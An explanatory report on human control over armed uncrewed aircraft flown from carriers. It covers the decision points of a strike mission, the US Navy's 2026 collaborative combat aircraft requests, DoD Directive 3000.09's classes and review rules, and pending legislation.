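# Human control over autonomous combat aircraft flown from aircraft carriers

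## How a carrier strike mission works and where people decide

An uncrewed combat aircraft is a jet that carries weapons but no people. A person may fly it remotely, or onboard software may fly it, and most current designs combine the two. Operating one from an aircraft carrier is harder than from a runway because a catapult launches it and, to land, it must catch a steel cable with a hook and stop within about a hundred metres.

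The US Navy launched an experimental jet of this kind from a carrier in 2013, dropped its plan for an armed successor a few years later, and in August 2026 asked industry for two armed prototypes. France's procurement agency issued a request for a carrier-capable combat aircraft in June 2026, and the Royal Navy is working towards a mixed crewed and uncrewed air wing by 2040, according to Naval News' *US Navy RFI Details Plans for Carrier-Based Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. China may be further along. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone*, describe its stealthy GJ-11 Sharp Sword as very mature and adapted for ships.

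With no pilot aboard, someone or something else has to decide when to fire. Other people can also stop a carrier strike, and most of them stay on the ship. This section follows a crewed mission from start to finish to show which decisions have to be made differently when the aircraft has no pilot.

### A crewed strike from planning to landing

A strike begins with a target and with a commander who has the power to approve an attack on it. That power is engagement authority, and the strike commander is the officer who holds it for the mission: often the admiral in charge of the carrier and its escorts, sometimes a more senior commander ashore. This officer can strike a target off the list, attach conditions to it or cancel the whole mission. Planners then match aircraft and weapons to targets, and the ship's staff fit the strike into the air plan, the day's schedule of launches and landings.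 The air operations officer supervises that schedule, according to the Navy training text *Air Ops Operating Positions*. A companion text, *CCA Operating Positions and Duties*, has the briefing information go out two and a half hours before launch to the bridge, the intelligence centre, the air wing commander and the squadrons, among others. (CCA in that title means carrier-controlled approach, an older use of the letters that has nothing to do with uncrewed aircraft.)

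Ordnance crews load the weapons with the safety devices in place. They arm them only shortly before launch, with the aircraft pointing in a safe direction and the pilot's hands in view, away from the switches. A crew that finds a fault can stop the aircraft from launching with that weapon.

According to Military Wiki, flight crews then inspect and board their aircraft about 45 minutes before launch, start engines at about 30 minutes, and taxi to the catapults at about 15, while the ship turns into the wind. An aircraft handling officer, not the pilot, plans each aircraft's route across the deck, and sailors in yellow shirts direct the pilot by hand signals, a few metres at a time. The air boss runs the flight deck from a glass-fronted room in the ship's tower, with what GG Archives' *Carrier-Specific Roles* calls "absolute authority over aircraft launch and recovery".

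Two people have to agree before the catapult fires. The pilot brings the engines to full power, checks the controls and salutes. The catapult officer, or "aircraft shooter" (MyNavyHR, *LDO 631X Aviation Deck*, 2023), checks the wind, the deck and the crew's signals, then gives the order to fire. Either can halt the launch until that order, but nobody can afterwards, because the catapult takes the aircraft to flying speed in two or three seconds.

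In transit, the pilot navigates, refuels from a tanker if planned, and steers around threats. A mission leader flying with the group can change the route or turn everyone back, and the strike commander can recall the aircraft as long as radio contact holds. Near the target, the pilot, or a second crew member in a two-seat jet, has to check what the sensors show against the description in the briefing. This may take little judgement for a building at known coordinates, but a great deal for one ship among many in a busy strait.

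The pilot then releases the weapon by switching on the weapons system and pressing the release button. The pilot must follow the rules of engagement and, on some missions, wait for a controller or commander to give final clearance over the radio. A pilot who has doubts can hold fire. Some newer weapons can be retargeted or aborted in flight, but with most weapons the decision can't be changed after release.

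As aircraft return, the ship's air traffic controllers put them in a landing order, or send them to an airfield ashore if they are short of fuel or the deck is blocked. The landing signal officer, an experienced carrier pilot who watches from beside the landing area, has the final say on each approach. The Navy training text *Landing Signal Officer* makes this officer responsible for safe recovery and tells student pilots that their safety depends on responding to the officer's calls. The strongest call is the wave-off, an order to break off and go around, which the pilot must obey. In a bolter, by contrast, the aircraft touches down, misses the cables and has to take off again. The Skyhawk Association's *Landing Signal Officer* gives a perfect landing 5.0 points, a bolter 2.5 and a wave-off 2.0. Landing signal officers also train pilots and certify them for carrier landings, as another Navy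 text, *Field Carrier Landing Practice (FCLP)*, explains. When software flies the aircraft, engineering tests take the place of this training and certification.

The table numbers these decision points. Its last column gives the kind of software that could take over the pilot's part. The next few paragraphs explain the terms used there.

| No. | Decision point | Who decides in a crewed mission | What that person can stop | Software that could take the pilot's part |
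|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target approval and planning | Strike commander, with planning staff | One target, or the whole strike | None: the decision precedes the flight |
| 2 | Loading and arming | Ordnance crew | A launch with a faulty or wrong weapon | None: the crew do this by hand |
| 3 | Movement on deck | Aircraft handling officer, under the air boss | Any movement on the flight deck | Flight autonomy |
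| 4 | Catapult launch | Catapult officer and pilot; air boss over both | That launch, until the catapult fires | Flight autonomy |
| 5 | Transit | Pilot and mission leader; strike commander by radio | The route, or the mission | Flight autonomy to navigate, mission autonomy to evade threats |
| 6 | Finding and identifying the target | Pilot or crew, sometimes with a controller | An attack on a wrong or doubtful target | Mission autonomy |
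| 7 | Weapon release | Pilot, within the rules of engagement and any clearance the strike commander requires | That release, until the weapon leaves | Mission autonomy, where policy permits |
| 8 | Return | Pilot, with the ship's air traffic controllers | A return to a blocked deck, by sending the aircraft elsewhere | Flight autonomy |
| 9 | Arrested landing | Landing signal officer; pilot; air boss | That approach, by a wave-off | Flight autonomy |

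At points 1 to 4 and again at point 9, someone on the ship or above it in the chain of command holds a veto, whether or not a pilot is aboard the aircraft. A landing signal officer can also wave off an uncrewed aircraft, provided the order reaches it. But at points 6 and 7, the pilot is often the only person close enough to notice that something is wrong, and may be the only one able to act in time.

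### Two kinds of autonomy, and two places for a person

Flight autonomy is software control of movement: taxiing, take-off, navigation, the landing pattern and landing. Mission autonomy is software control of tactics, which can range from evading a missile to proposing or choosing targets. The Navy also treated the two separately when it asked companies about them in July 2026. Its examples of flight autonomy were the carrier landing pattern and taxiing, and its examples of mission autonomy were "dynamic tasking / retasking, threat evasion, automated aerial refueling" (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Wants 1,000 Mile Combat Radius For Carrier Based Tactical Drone Fleets*).

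That second list is slightly odd, because refuelling in the air takes precise flying and seems to belong with landing. Retasking is vaguer, and the Navy's phrase could mean two things. A person could send the aircraft to a new target and the software work out how to get there, which would leave point 6 largely with people. Or the software could pick the new target, in which case point 6 would no longer be largely with people.

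The two kinds of software may also come from different companies. In June 2026 the Air Force bought mission autonomy for its own uncrewed fighters under separate contracts from the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this approach "software sold separately". It lets the service update tactics without changing the airframe, so an aircraft's conduct at points 6 and 7 could change between deployments while it looks and lands exactly as before. Mark Jbeily, a Navy instructor pilot, raised the problem of trust in an interview for TWZ's *Navy Carrier-Based ‘Loyal Wingman’ Drone Development Suddenly Pushes Forward*. Jbeily said that pilots trust someone who wears a pilot's wings because the wearer has completed a known course of training and will behave predictably. Jbeily asked how to build the same trust in software, including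 some way to find out afterwards why it did what it did.

A person is in the loop if each attack needs their approval, and on the loop if an attack goes ahead unless they step in. The flight deck has a rough parallel for each. The catapult officer is like a person in the loop, because no aircraft launches without that officer's signal. The landing signal officer is closer to being on the loop, because an approach, once begun, mostly continues unless that officer breaks it off.

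Having a person in the loop differs from having one on the loop when the supervisor doesn't respond, whether because they are busy or unsure or because the data connection drops (a "lost link"). With a person in the loop, the aircraft keeps its weapon because it needs approval to release it, whereas with a person on the loop it releases the weapon unless that person objects. US policy on autonomous weapons uses more exact categories, but they are based on this difference.

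The two distinctions are also independent of each other. A person can be in the loop at point 7 but have no part in point 6, approving or rejecting a target that software found, labelled and displayed. The person still formally makes the decision, but its value depends on what they can check in the time available.

### The aircraft, and the detour through a tanker

Three American aircraft appear repeatedly in the evidence. Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs, which were stealthy, tailless demonstrators. They flew for about five years from 2011, and in 2013 one of them made the first catapult launch of its kind, from USS George H.W. Bush, according to FlightGlobal. Each had room inside for two 2,000-pound weapons.

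Boeing's MQ-25 Stingray is an unarmed tanker with a secondary surveillance role. The production model, the MQ-25A, first flew in April 2026, and the Navy approved it for low-rate production in May, according to Lobeda (2026), in *Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*. Trevithick reported in July that the Navy hoped to declare it operational in 2027, three years late. Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) gives 2029 as the date for its integration into the fleet. The third aircraft, the Navy's planned collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), does not exist yet. It would be an armed jet that flies missions with crewed fighters under a person's direction. Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman had contracts for concept designs by August 2025.

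The Navy's plans for carrier drones went from an armed design to a tanker, then back to an armed design. The X-47B was supposed to lead to an operational aircraft under the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) programme. The Navy had aimed for a strike radius of up to 2,000 nautical miles, or surveillance orbits 1,200 nautical miles from the ship, though Trevithick notes that the payload requirement kept changing. In the mid-2010s the Navy turned UCLASS into a tanker programme, which produced the MQ-25.

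The Navy's reasons for the cancellation are still disputed. It argued publicly that its Super Hornet fighters were spending many of their sorties refuelling other Super Hornets, and that an uncrewed tanker would free them for combat while deck crews got used to working around uncrewed aircraft. Critics inside and outside Congress thought the Navy was giving up a long-range bomber it would badly need in the Pacific. Newdick and Rogoway side with the critics, and write that many see the cancellation as short-sighted and even reckless. Trevithick calls the reasons "still not entirely clear". None of these three writers cites unease about software firing weapons as the cause, so the cancellation is poor evidence that the Navy once backed away from armed autonomy on principle.

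### What the Navy asked for in 2026

The Navy issued the first of the year's two requests on July 14, according to The Air Current. It asked what industry could offer for eight missions, from strike to logistics. Companies could propose one aircraft for several missions or a family of aircraft. They also had to estimate the date of a first landing aboard ship, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy seeks industry concepts for next-generation carrier-based uncrewed aircraft family*. For any attack mission, the aircraft must deliver its effects at least 1,000 nautical miles from the carrier without refuelling. The F-35C, the Navy's longest-range current fighter, can reach about 670. Trevithick points out that "delivering effects" could include flying part of the way and firing a long-range missile to cover the rest.

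The distance affects human control because direct radio links run in nearly straight lines, and an aircraft at 40,000 feet drops below the ship's horizon at roughly 250 nautical miles. Past that, a person on the carrier needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay the signal, and an enemy can jam or destroy either. A jet cruising at 450 knots would take a little over two hours to reach 1,000 nautical miles, most of it beyond direct contact. People can control an aircraft over such distances when nobody interferes. Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (October 2026) described how USS Ronald Reagan, while at sea, connected to and controlled an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away.

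The second request, dated August 31, is much more definite. The Navy wants two working CCA prototypes. DefenseScoop's *Navy kicks off search for first increment of CCA drones* reports that the first flight is due within two years of a contract and shore-based carrier certification within three. That certification involves proving on land that the aircraft can handle catapults and arresting cables. Each aircraft should carry four external weapons of up to 2,500 pounds each and cost about $30 million, double the figure Navy officials gave in 2024, when they spoke of an aircraft cheap enough to lose. The Air Force's first CCAs are built around a pair of air-to-air missiles, whereas a 10,000-pound load suits attacks on ships and ground targets, where identification at point 6 can be hardest.

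The Navy wants existing air wing personnel to operate the aircraft through the MD-5 control system, which it built for the MQ-25, according to Defense News' *US Navy unveils new specs for carrier based collaborative combat aircraft* (2026). It also asks for ideas on a deck-handling system that would work for every uncrewed aircraft aboard, need no extra deck crew, and function under emission control, when a ship shuts down its radios and radars to avoid detection. The request covers only launch, recovery and movement on deck, but a carrier with its radios off will also struggle to send approvals to an aircraft far away.

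On autonomy the Navy asks for a great deal. Newdick and Rogoway report that it wants flight and mission autonomy to support the aircraft from launch through recovery, room for other companies' mission software, and demonstrations with one aircraft and with several. A first usable version of the mission autonomy is due six months after the award, a year and a half before the deadline for first flight, according to Camden (2026), in *Navy Issues RFI for Carrier-Based Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes*. The Navy does not mean to wait for the prototypes before it starts learning, either. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Looking To Field ‘Surrogate’ CCAs As Program Begins* reported in September that it was looking for stand-in aircraft to practise with, and by November it was preparing to send the MQ-25 to a carrier, in the words of Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As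 Carrier Tests Loom*, "for the first time". (An earlier prototype had already done deck-handling trials on one.)

None of the detailed accounts of the August request, from Defense News, DefenseScoop, Camden, Naval News or Newdick and Rogoway, mentions a clause on who approves weapon release. This does not show that the request lacks one, because reporters on such a story focus on range, payload and price. Even if it does lack one, the Navy could reasonably have left the matter to existing policy, since a request for information is an early survey of the market.

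Newdick and Rogoway come closest to an answer with their interpretation that the aircraft will not depend on continuous supervision from a crewed jet. People could still have a role at point 7. An operator at an MD-5 station might have to approve each release over a long-distance link. Or the strike commander could approve a particular target before launch, much as with a cruise missile, and the aircraft could then attack it without further contact. A lost link would stop the attack under the first arrangement, but not necessarily under the second. The request as reported is compatible with both, so the choice depends on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and the orders a commander gives under it.

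## What US policy on autonomous weapons requires

Under Pentagon policy, an aircraft is semi-autonomous if a person approves each weapon release or approves one particular target before launch. Semi-autonomous aircraft need no special permission from Washington, but the policy treats an aircraft differently if its software chooses the target.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons. A directive is an internal order that binds the armed services but isn't a law. The latest public version took effect on January 25 of that year.

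### The text in force

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days, until September 3, to update it and required a review every year afterwards. No updated text had appeared publicly by December 5, 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or withheld the new version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new guidance would be secret in any case. The 2023 text is therefore the best public evidence of the current rule, though a newer version may have replaced it.

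The memorandum gives little indication of what an update would change. It orders faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system "and take corrective action as needed", which is closer to having a person on the loop than in the loop.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives two reactions from June. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would rush out a policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

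The 2023 version replaced the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the Pentagon had amended in 2017, but only to correct titles and references. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz said that the new text left the approval requirements unchanged and called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements." He explained that Pentagon rules require a decision on every directive after ten years. His description of the changes is mostly right, but several of them affect uncrewed aircraft in particular.

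### What falls outside it

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided missiles that can select targets automatically, from design to use in combat. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided bombs, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also excludes unarmed platforms, whether crewed, remotely operated or autonomous.

The MQ-25 is therefore outside the directive as long as it remains a tanker, because it applies no force. The Navy can let software taxi, launch and land it without a review under this policy. The directive would apply if the Navy armed it with a missile. The Navy can learn a lot about flight autonomy and the MD-5 control system from the MQ-25 programme, but the programme sets no precedent for how the Pentagon would classify an armed carrier aircraft.

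The MQ-25's secondary role, surveillance, is a harder case. Suppose its software picks out a ship and passes the position to a fighter, which fires. The MQ-25 carried no weapon, but its software did much of the finding and identifying of the target (point 6 in the table of decision points). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 text has no such explicit rule. It takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's general dictionary, which leaves some room for argument about where a weapon system ends.

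### Human judgment, time and area

The central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An admiral may exercise that judgment by approving the target hours before launch. The requirement does not oblige anyone to watch the attack or approve the moment of release.

Pentagon officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than this. One told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the phrase "in the loop" doesn't appear in the directive's rules or definitions, and the text provides for weapons that need no further operator input once activated. The official may have been describing practice, which can be stricter than the policy.

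The directive is more concrete about time and place. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time frame and geographic area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, a commander might give an aircraft 40 minutes to attack a particular ship inside a rectangle of sea. If the time runs out or the ship leaves the rectangle, the aircraft must break off or get an operator to extend the limits.

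The Department of Defense's 2012 text set a time limit but no limit on area. It also required the weapon to "seek" operator input, where the 2023 text says "obtain". An aircraft that radios for permission and hears nothing back has sought input but hasn't obtained it. It isn't clear that the drafters meant anything by the change, but on a plain reading the newer wording is stricter for an aircraft out of contact. The testing and training requirement, however, is looser in the 2023 text, which only requires measures that provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, where the 2012 measures had to "ensure" it.

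The interface, meaning the screens and controls through which a person supervises the weapon, has its own requirements:

- Trained operators must be able to understand it readily. It should show, for example, which actions they have to perform and which ones the system will perform.
- It must give transparent feedback on the system's status.
- It must give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

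The underlying technology and data must also be transparent to the relevant staff, who must be able to audit and explain them. This partly answers Jbeily's question about how to find out afterwards why software acted as it did. But the directive sets no maximum number of aircraft per operator and no minimum time for an operator to look at a target, so an interface could meet every requirement on the list and still leave the operator four seconds to decide.

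### Three classes of weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.

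A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator keeps control of the choice of target. In a carrier strike, software could therefore do nearly all the work at point 6 and time the release at point 7, and the aircraft would still be semi-autonomous.

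Many existing missiles are also semi-autonomous. Some lock on to a target only after launch, when their seeker switches on and scans the area ahead. They qualify as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets an operator selected. Whether such a missile qualifies therefore depends partly on where and when the crew fires it, and on what other ships are nearby.

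The policy defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but as semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon may therefore meet both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. Anduril has advertised them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target. The same drone could be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its settings and its unit's procedures.

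The term "specific target group" matters for attacks on ships because it allows an operator to select several targets at once. The directive defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels or formation of tanks, rather than a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. An operator may select "the four ships now leaving that port" but not "enemy destroyers".

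The Pentagon's definition excludes broad categories of targets, but Just Security criticizes the Pentagon for not making clear how tightly a target group must be bounded. In the article's example, a brigade launches drones at a tank formation that a scout spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition leaves open whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

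For a carrier aircraft flying 1,000 nautical miles, the delay would be a little over two hours. In that time a ship making 25 knots can move about 55 nautical miles, so it could be anywhere in a circle of almost 10,000 square nautical miles. Four ships that were sailing as a flotilla when the operator selected them may be far apart when the aircraft arrives, with merchant ships and other navies' vessels between them. If the aircraft has tracked each ship throughout, its targets are still the ones the operator selected. If it has to search the area for ships that look similar, it is arguably selecting targets itself. The directive does not define the boundary between these two cases.

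### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A working group of officials, testers and lawyers prepares the papers.

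Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps the weapon within its limits of time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also look at the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Training and doctrine must be ready, someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and the full legal review must be complete.

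Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review and go through the normal procedures for buying weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft by intercepting attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
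- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Both exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, but the directive doesn't address whether a crewed fighter does.

The 2023 version added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. It also extended the exemption for crewed platforms, which the 2012 text had limited to "onboard" defence, to include "networked" defence, so the weapon no longer has to be on the ship it protects. For an armed drone that flies ahead of a carrier, these changes removed two likely reasons for a senior review, though Horowitz may be right that they were minor for the armed forces as a whole.

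A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes is reviewed as an autonomous weapon. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This could matter a great deal if the Navy buys mission software separately from the aircraft, as the Air Force does, because a new version might make the CCA better at recognising ships or let it hunt a new class of them. Someone would then have to decide whether the change was substantial enough to need a new review. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a service asks. Pentagon buying rules must require a written record when a programme decides that its weapon is exempt.

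The timing of senior review also leaves a gap. Formal development begins at a set milestone for the largest programmes, and after a preliminary design review for the others. Horowitz said the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. The Navy wants a first usable version of its CCA's mission autonomy six months after it awards a contract, which could well be before formal development begins. Companies might then write and demonstrate the software that picks out targets before any senior official has reviewed it.

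In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Under the 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, so the duty probably survives. The AGORA database of AI laws lists a provision in last year's defence act, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, under the heading "Notification of waivers". According to AGORA's summary, the provision adds legal reviews to an earlier section on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

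### One aircraft in three modes

The Navy's planned CCA could attack a ship that an operator chose, attack any warship within a set area of sea, or defend itself and the carrier. The table classifies each mode under the 2023 directive and includes some variants that change the classification.

| What the aircraft does | Class | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks one ship that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
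| Attacks any warship in a box of sea, with no one able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Attacks any warship in the box, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, both times |
| Finds warships in the box and waits for an operator to select one | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots down a missile aimed at itself, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
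| Shoots down missiles aimed at the carrier, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Attacks the ship that launched those missiles, on its own initiative | Autonomous | Yes, both times |

An aircraft can be exempt from senior approval when it attacks a ship that an operator selected before launch or over a link during the flight. The aircraft can then find its own route, recognise the ship and fire at a time it chooses. But if the aircraft has any mode in which the Navy intends it to select targets for an attack, the whole aircraft needs senior approval, even if a particular squadron never uses that mode.

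An aircraft sent to attack any warship within a set area counts as autonomous and needs approval, because "any warship" is a general class and the operator hasn't selected a specific target group. Setting the area meets a separate requirement. Having a person watch doesn't remove the need for approval, because the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only defence. If the aircraft has to wait for an operator to select a ship, it is semi-autonomous. The two versions can have identical sensors and recognition software, and may differ by only one setting.

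Whether an aircraft is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous can also depend on what the operator knows. Suppose reconnaissance has just shown that the only warships in the box are the four ships of one enemy flotilla. An operator who selects that flotilla has chosen a specific target group, and the aircraft may attack it as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sends the same aircraft to the same box without that information, the aircraft is autonomous. The aircraft would behave the same way even if a neutral country's warship had entered the box after the reconnaissance.

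A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) defending itself comes under the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, and one defending the carrier comes under the exemption for crewed platforms. The second exemption would also cover a CCA protecting the crewed fighter beside it, but it is limited to "local defense", which the directive doesn't define. A CCA circling 20 miles from the carrier presumably qualifies. The case is much harder to make for one 300 miles away that shoots at aircraft that may be on their way to attack. Both exemptions cover intercepting an attack, while destroying the attacker's ship is a separate decision.

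Supervision is the weak point of this mode. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about half a minute. In that time, an operator 1,000 nautical miles away would have to receive the warning, understand it and send a stop order, over a relay that the enemy may be jamming. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by its design, so an aircraft might keep that label, and the exemption that comes with it, even when its operator can't reach it. The reviewers might read the definition more strictly, but the text doesn't require them to.

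On a straightforward reading of the policy, the Navy would not need senior review to buy a CCA that attacks only ships an operator has selected and defends itself and the carrier under supervision. That would probably cover most of what the Navy has publicly described. Only a mode for hunting ships by category would clearly need the review.

### When the link fails

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An aircraft that lost its link could still attack the ship its operator had chosen, but could not choose a different one.

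That sentence is missing from the 2023 text, and no other single sentence replaces it. Parts of it survive in three other places:

- the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which limits it to targets that an operator has selected, with or without a link;
- the definition of failure, which lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes, so that designers have to reduce the risk of unintended attacks when a link drops;
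- the duty to stop or obtain operator input when an engagement goes outside its time or area.

Deleting the 2012 rule probably made less practical difference than it might seem. A weapon had to meet that rule to avoid senior review, but one that didn't could still be submitted to senior officials for approval. If the Navy intends an aircraft to start choosing targets when it loses contact, the aircraft still needs approval, now because it has an autonomous mode.

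But engineers could test the old sentence by cutting the link and seeing whether the aircraft attacked anything new. The 2023 duty to minimise failures is vaguer. Under the directive's definition, minimising failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets", and the directive gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable after a link drops.

Both versions of the policy allow weapons to do a great deal while out of contact with their operators. In Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, according to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue if they lost the signal. Under US definitions, the drones would be semi-autonomous as long as they attacked only those groups. A carrier aircraft could do much the same at far greater range.

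### How much judgment is appropriate

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, has criticised the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as vague. The phrase sets no minimum, so two reviewers could both apply the directive correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same design. If an aircraft were designed to hunt ships within a set area, one reviewer could find the design adequate because an admiral chose the area, while the other could reject it because nobody looked at the ships.

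The US government has replied that the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement reported by Just Security, its mission to the United Nations argued that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. This is a fair point about the extremes. Requiring a person to approve every shot at a salvo of incoming missiles would lose the ship, but someone choosing a target in a crowded strait has good reason to check it again.

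But the reply explains only why there can't be one level for every weapon. The Pentagon could still set a minimum for each common situation, such as attacks on ships beyond radio range. The public text doesn't do so and leaves the question to the people who review each weapon and the commanders who use it. Those commanders must also follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, which can be much more specific.

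### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress may put some of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on June 10, 2026, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its provisions in detail. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then lists what a weapon must have:

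- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene in an engagement or end it;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of the text came from Democratic senators, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep human authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

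NOTUS points out that the bill still doesn't describe what appropriate judgment would look like, but its list of requirements would change the rules for some weapons. The directive permits a fully autonomous weapon with no supervision if the senior officials approve it. The Senate text, as Liang summarises it, would require every covered system to allow supervision and intervention. For a CCA out of contact 1,000 miles from its carrier, compliance would depend on whether a weapon "allows" supervision when it has the equipment for it but no working link. The requirement to record targeting logic is easier to apply and would help investigators after a mistaken attack.

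The bill would make the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that the weapons work as expected against an enemy that adapts, but the administration's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a much less detailed version on June 5. Liang reports that it would direct the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leave the details to the department. Neither text is confirmed to have advanced beyond committee approval. The two chambers normally reconcile their versions late in the year, so the Senate's list may be changed or dropped, and the Pentagon could finish its own update before the House's instruction becomes law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy in this field can be out of date six months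 after it is written.

### Who would write the doctrine

The directive also tasks the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs with developing joint doctrine (guidance on how forces should fight) for autonomous weapons, and each service with developing doctrine, tactics and training for its own. The Navy would therefore write most of the instructions that an operator at an MD-5 station follows for a carrier-based CCA.

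A new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, could change that. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command should reach its first operational capability by October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It needs legislation to become a full combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

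The mission in the memo is mainly to build large numbers of uncrewed systems cheaply, so a carrier jet at $30 million apiece may not be the command's first concern. The wording that Vincent quotes doesn't include doctrine, but the Senate bill proposes a robotics and autonomous systems command responsible for joint training and "doctrine development", among other things. If Congress gives the new command that role, the Navy could share decisions such as when a CCA operator must look at the sensor picture before selecting a ship.

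The memo may also affect who that operator is. It set a December 4 deadline for directing the services on career fields and ratings (enlisted specialties) for robotics. The Navy, however, has said it wants existing air wing personnel to run the aircraft. The two may be compatible, since the Navy could create a robotics specialty within the air wing. None of the reported plans takes the senior reviews away from the officials who now conduct them.

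### From the text to practice

The directive sets out what a programme must do and whose approval it needs, but not which weapons have been through the process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials were, in effect, refusing to discuss which systems had been or would be reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many autonomous weapons the senior officials have approved or rejected, if any.

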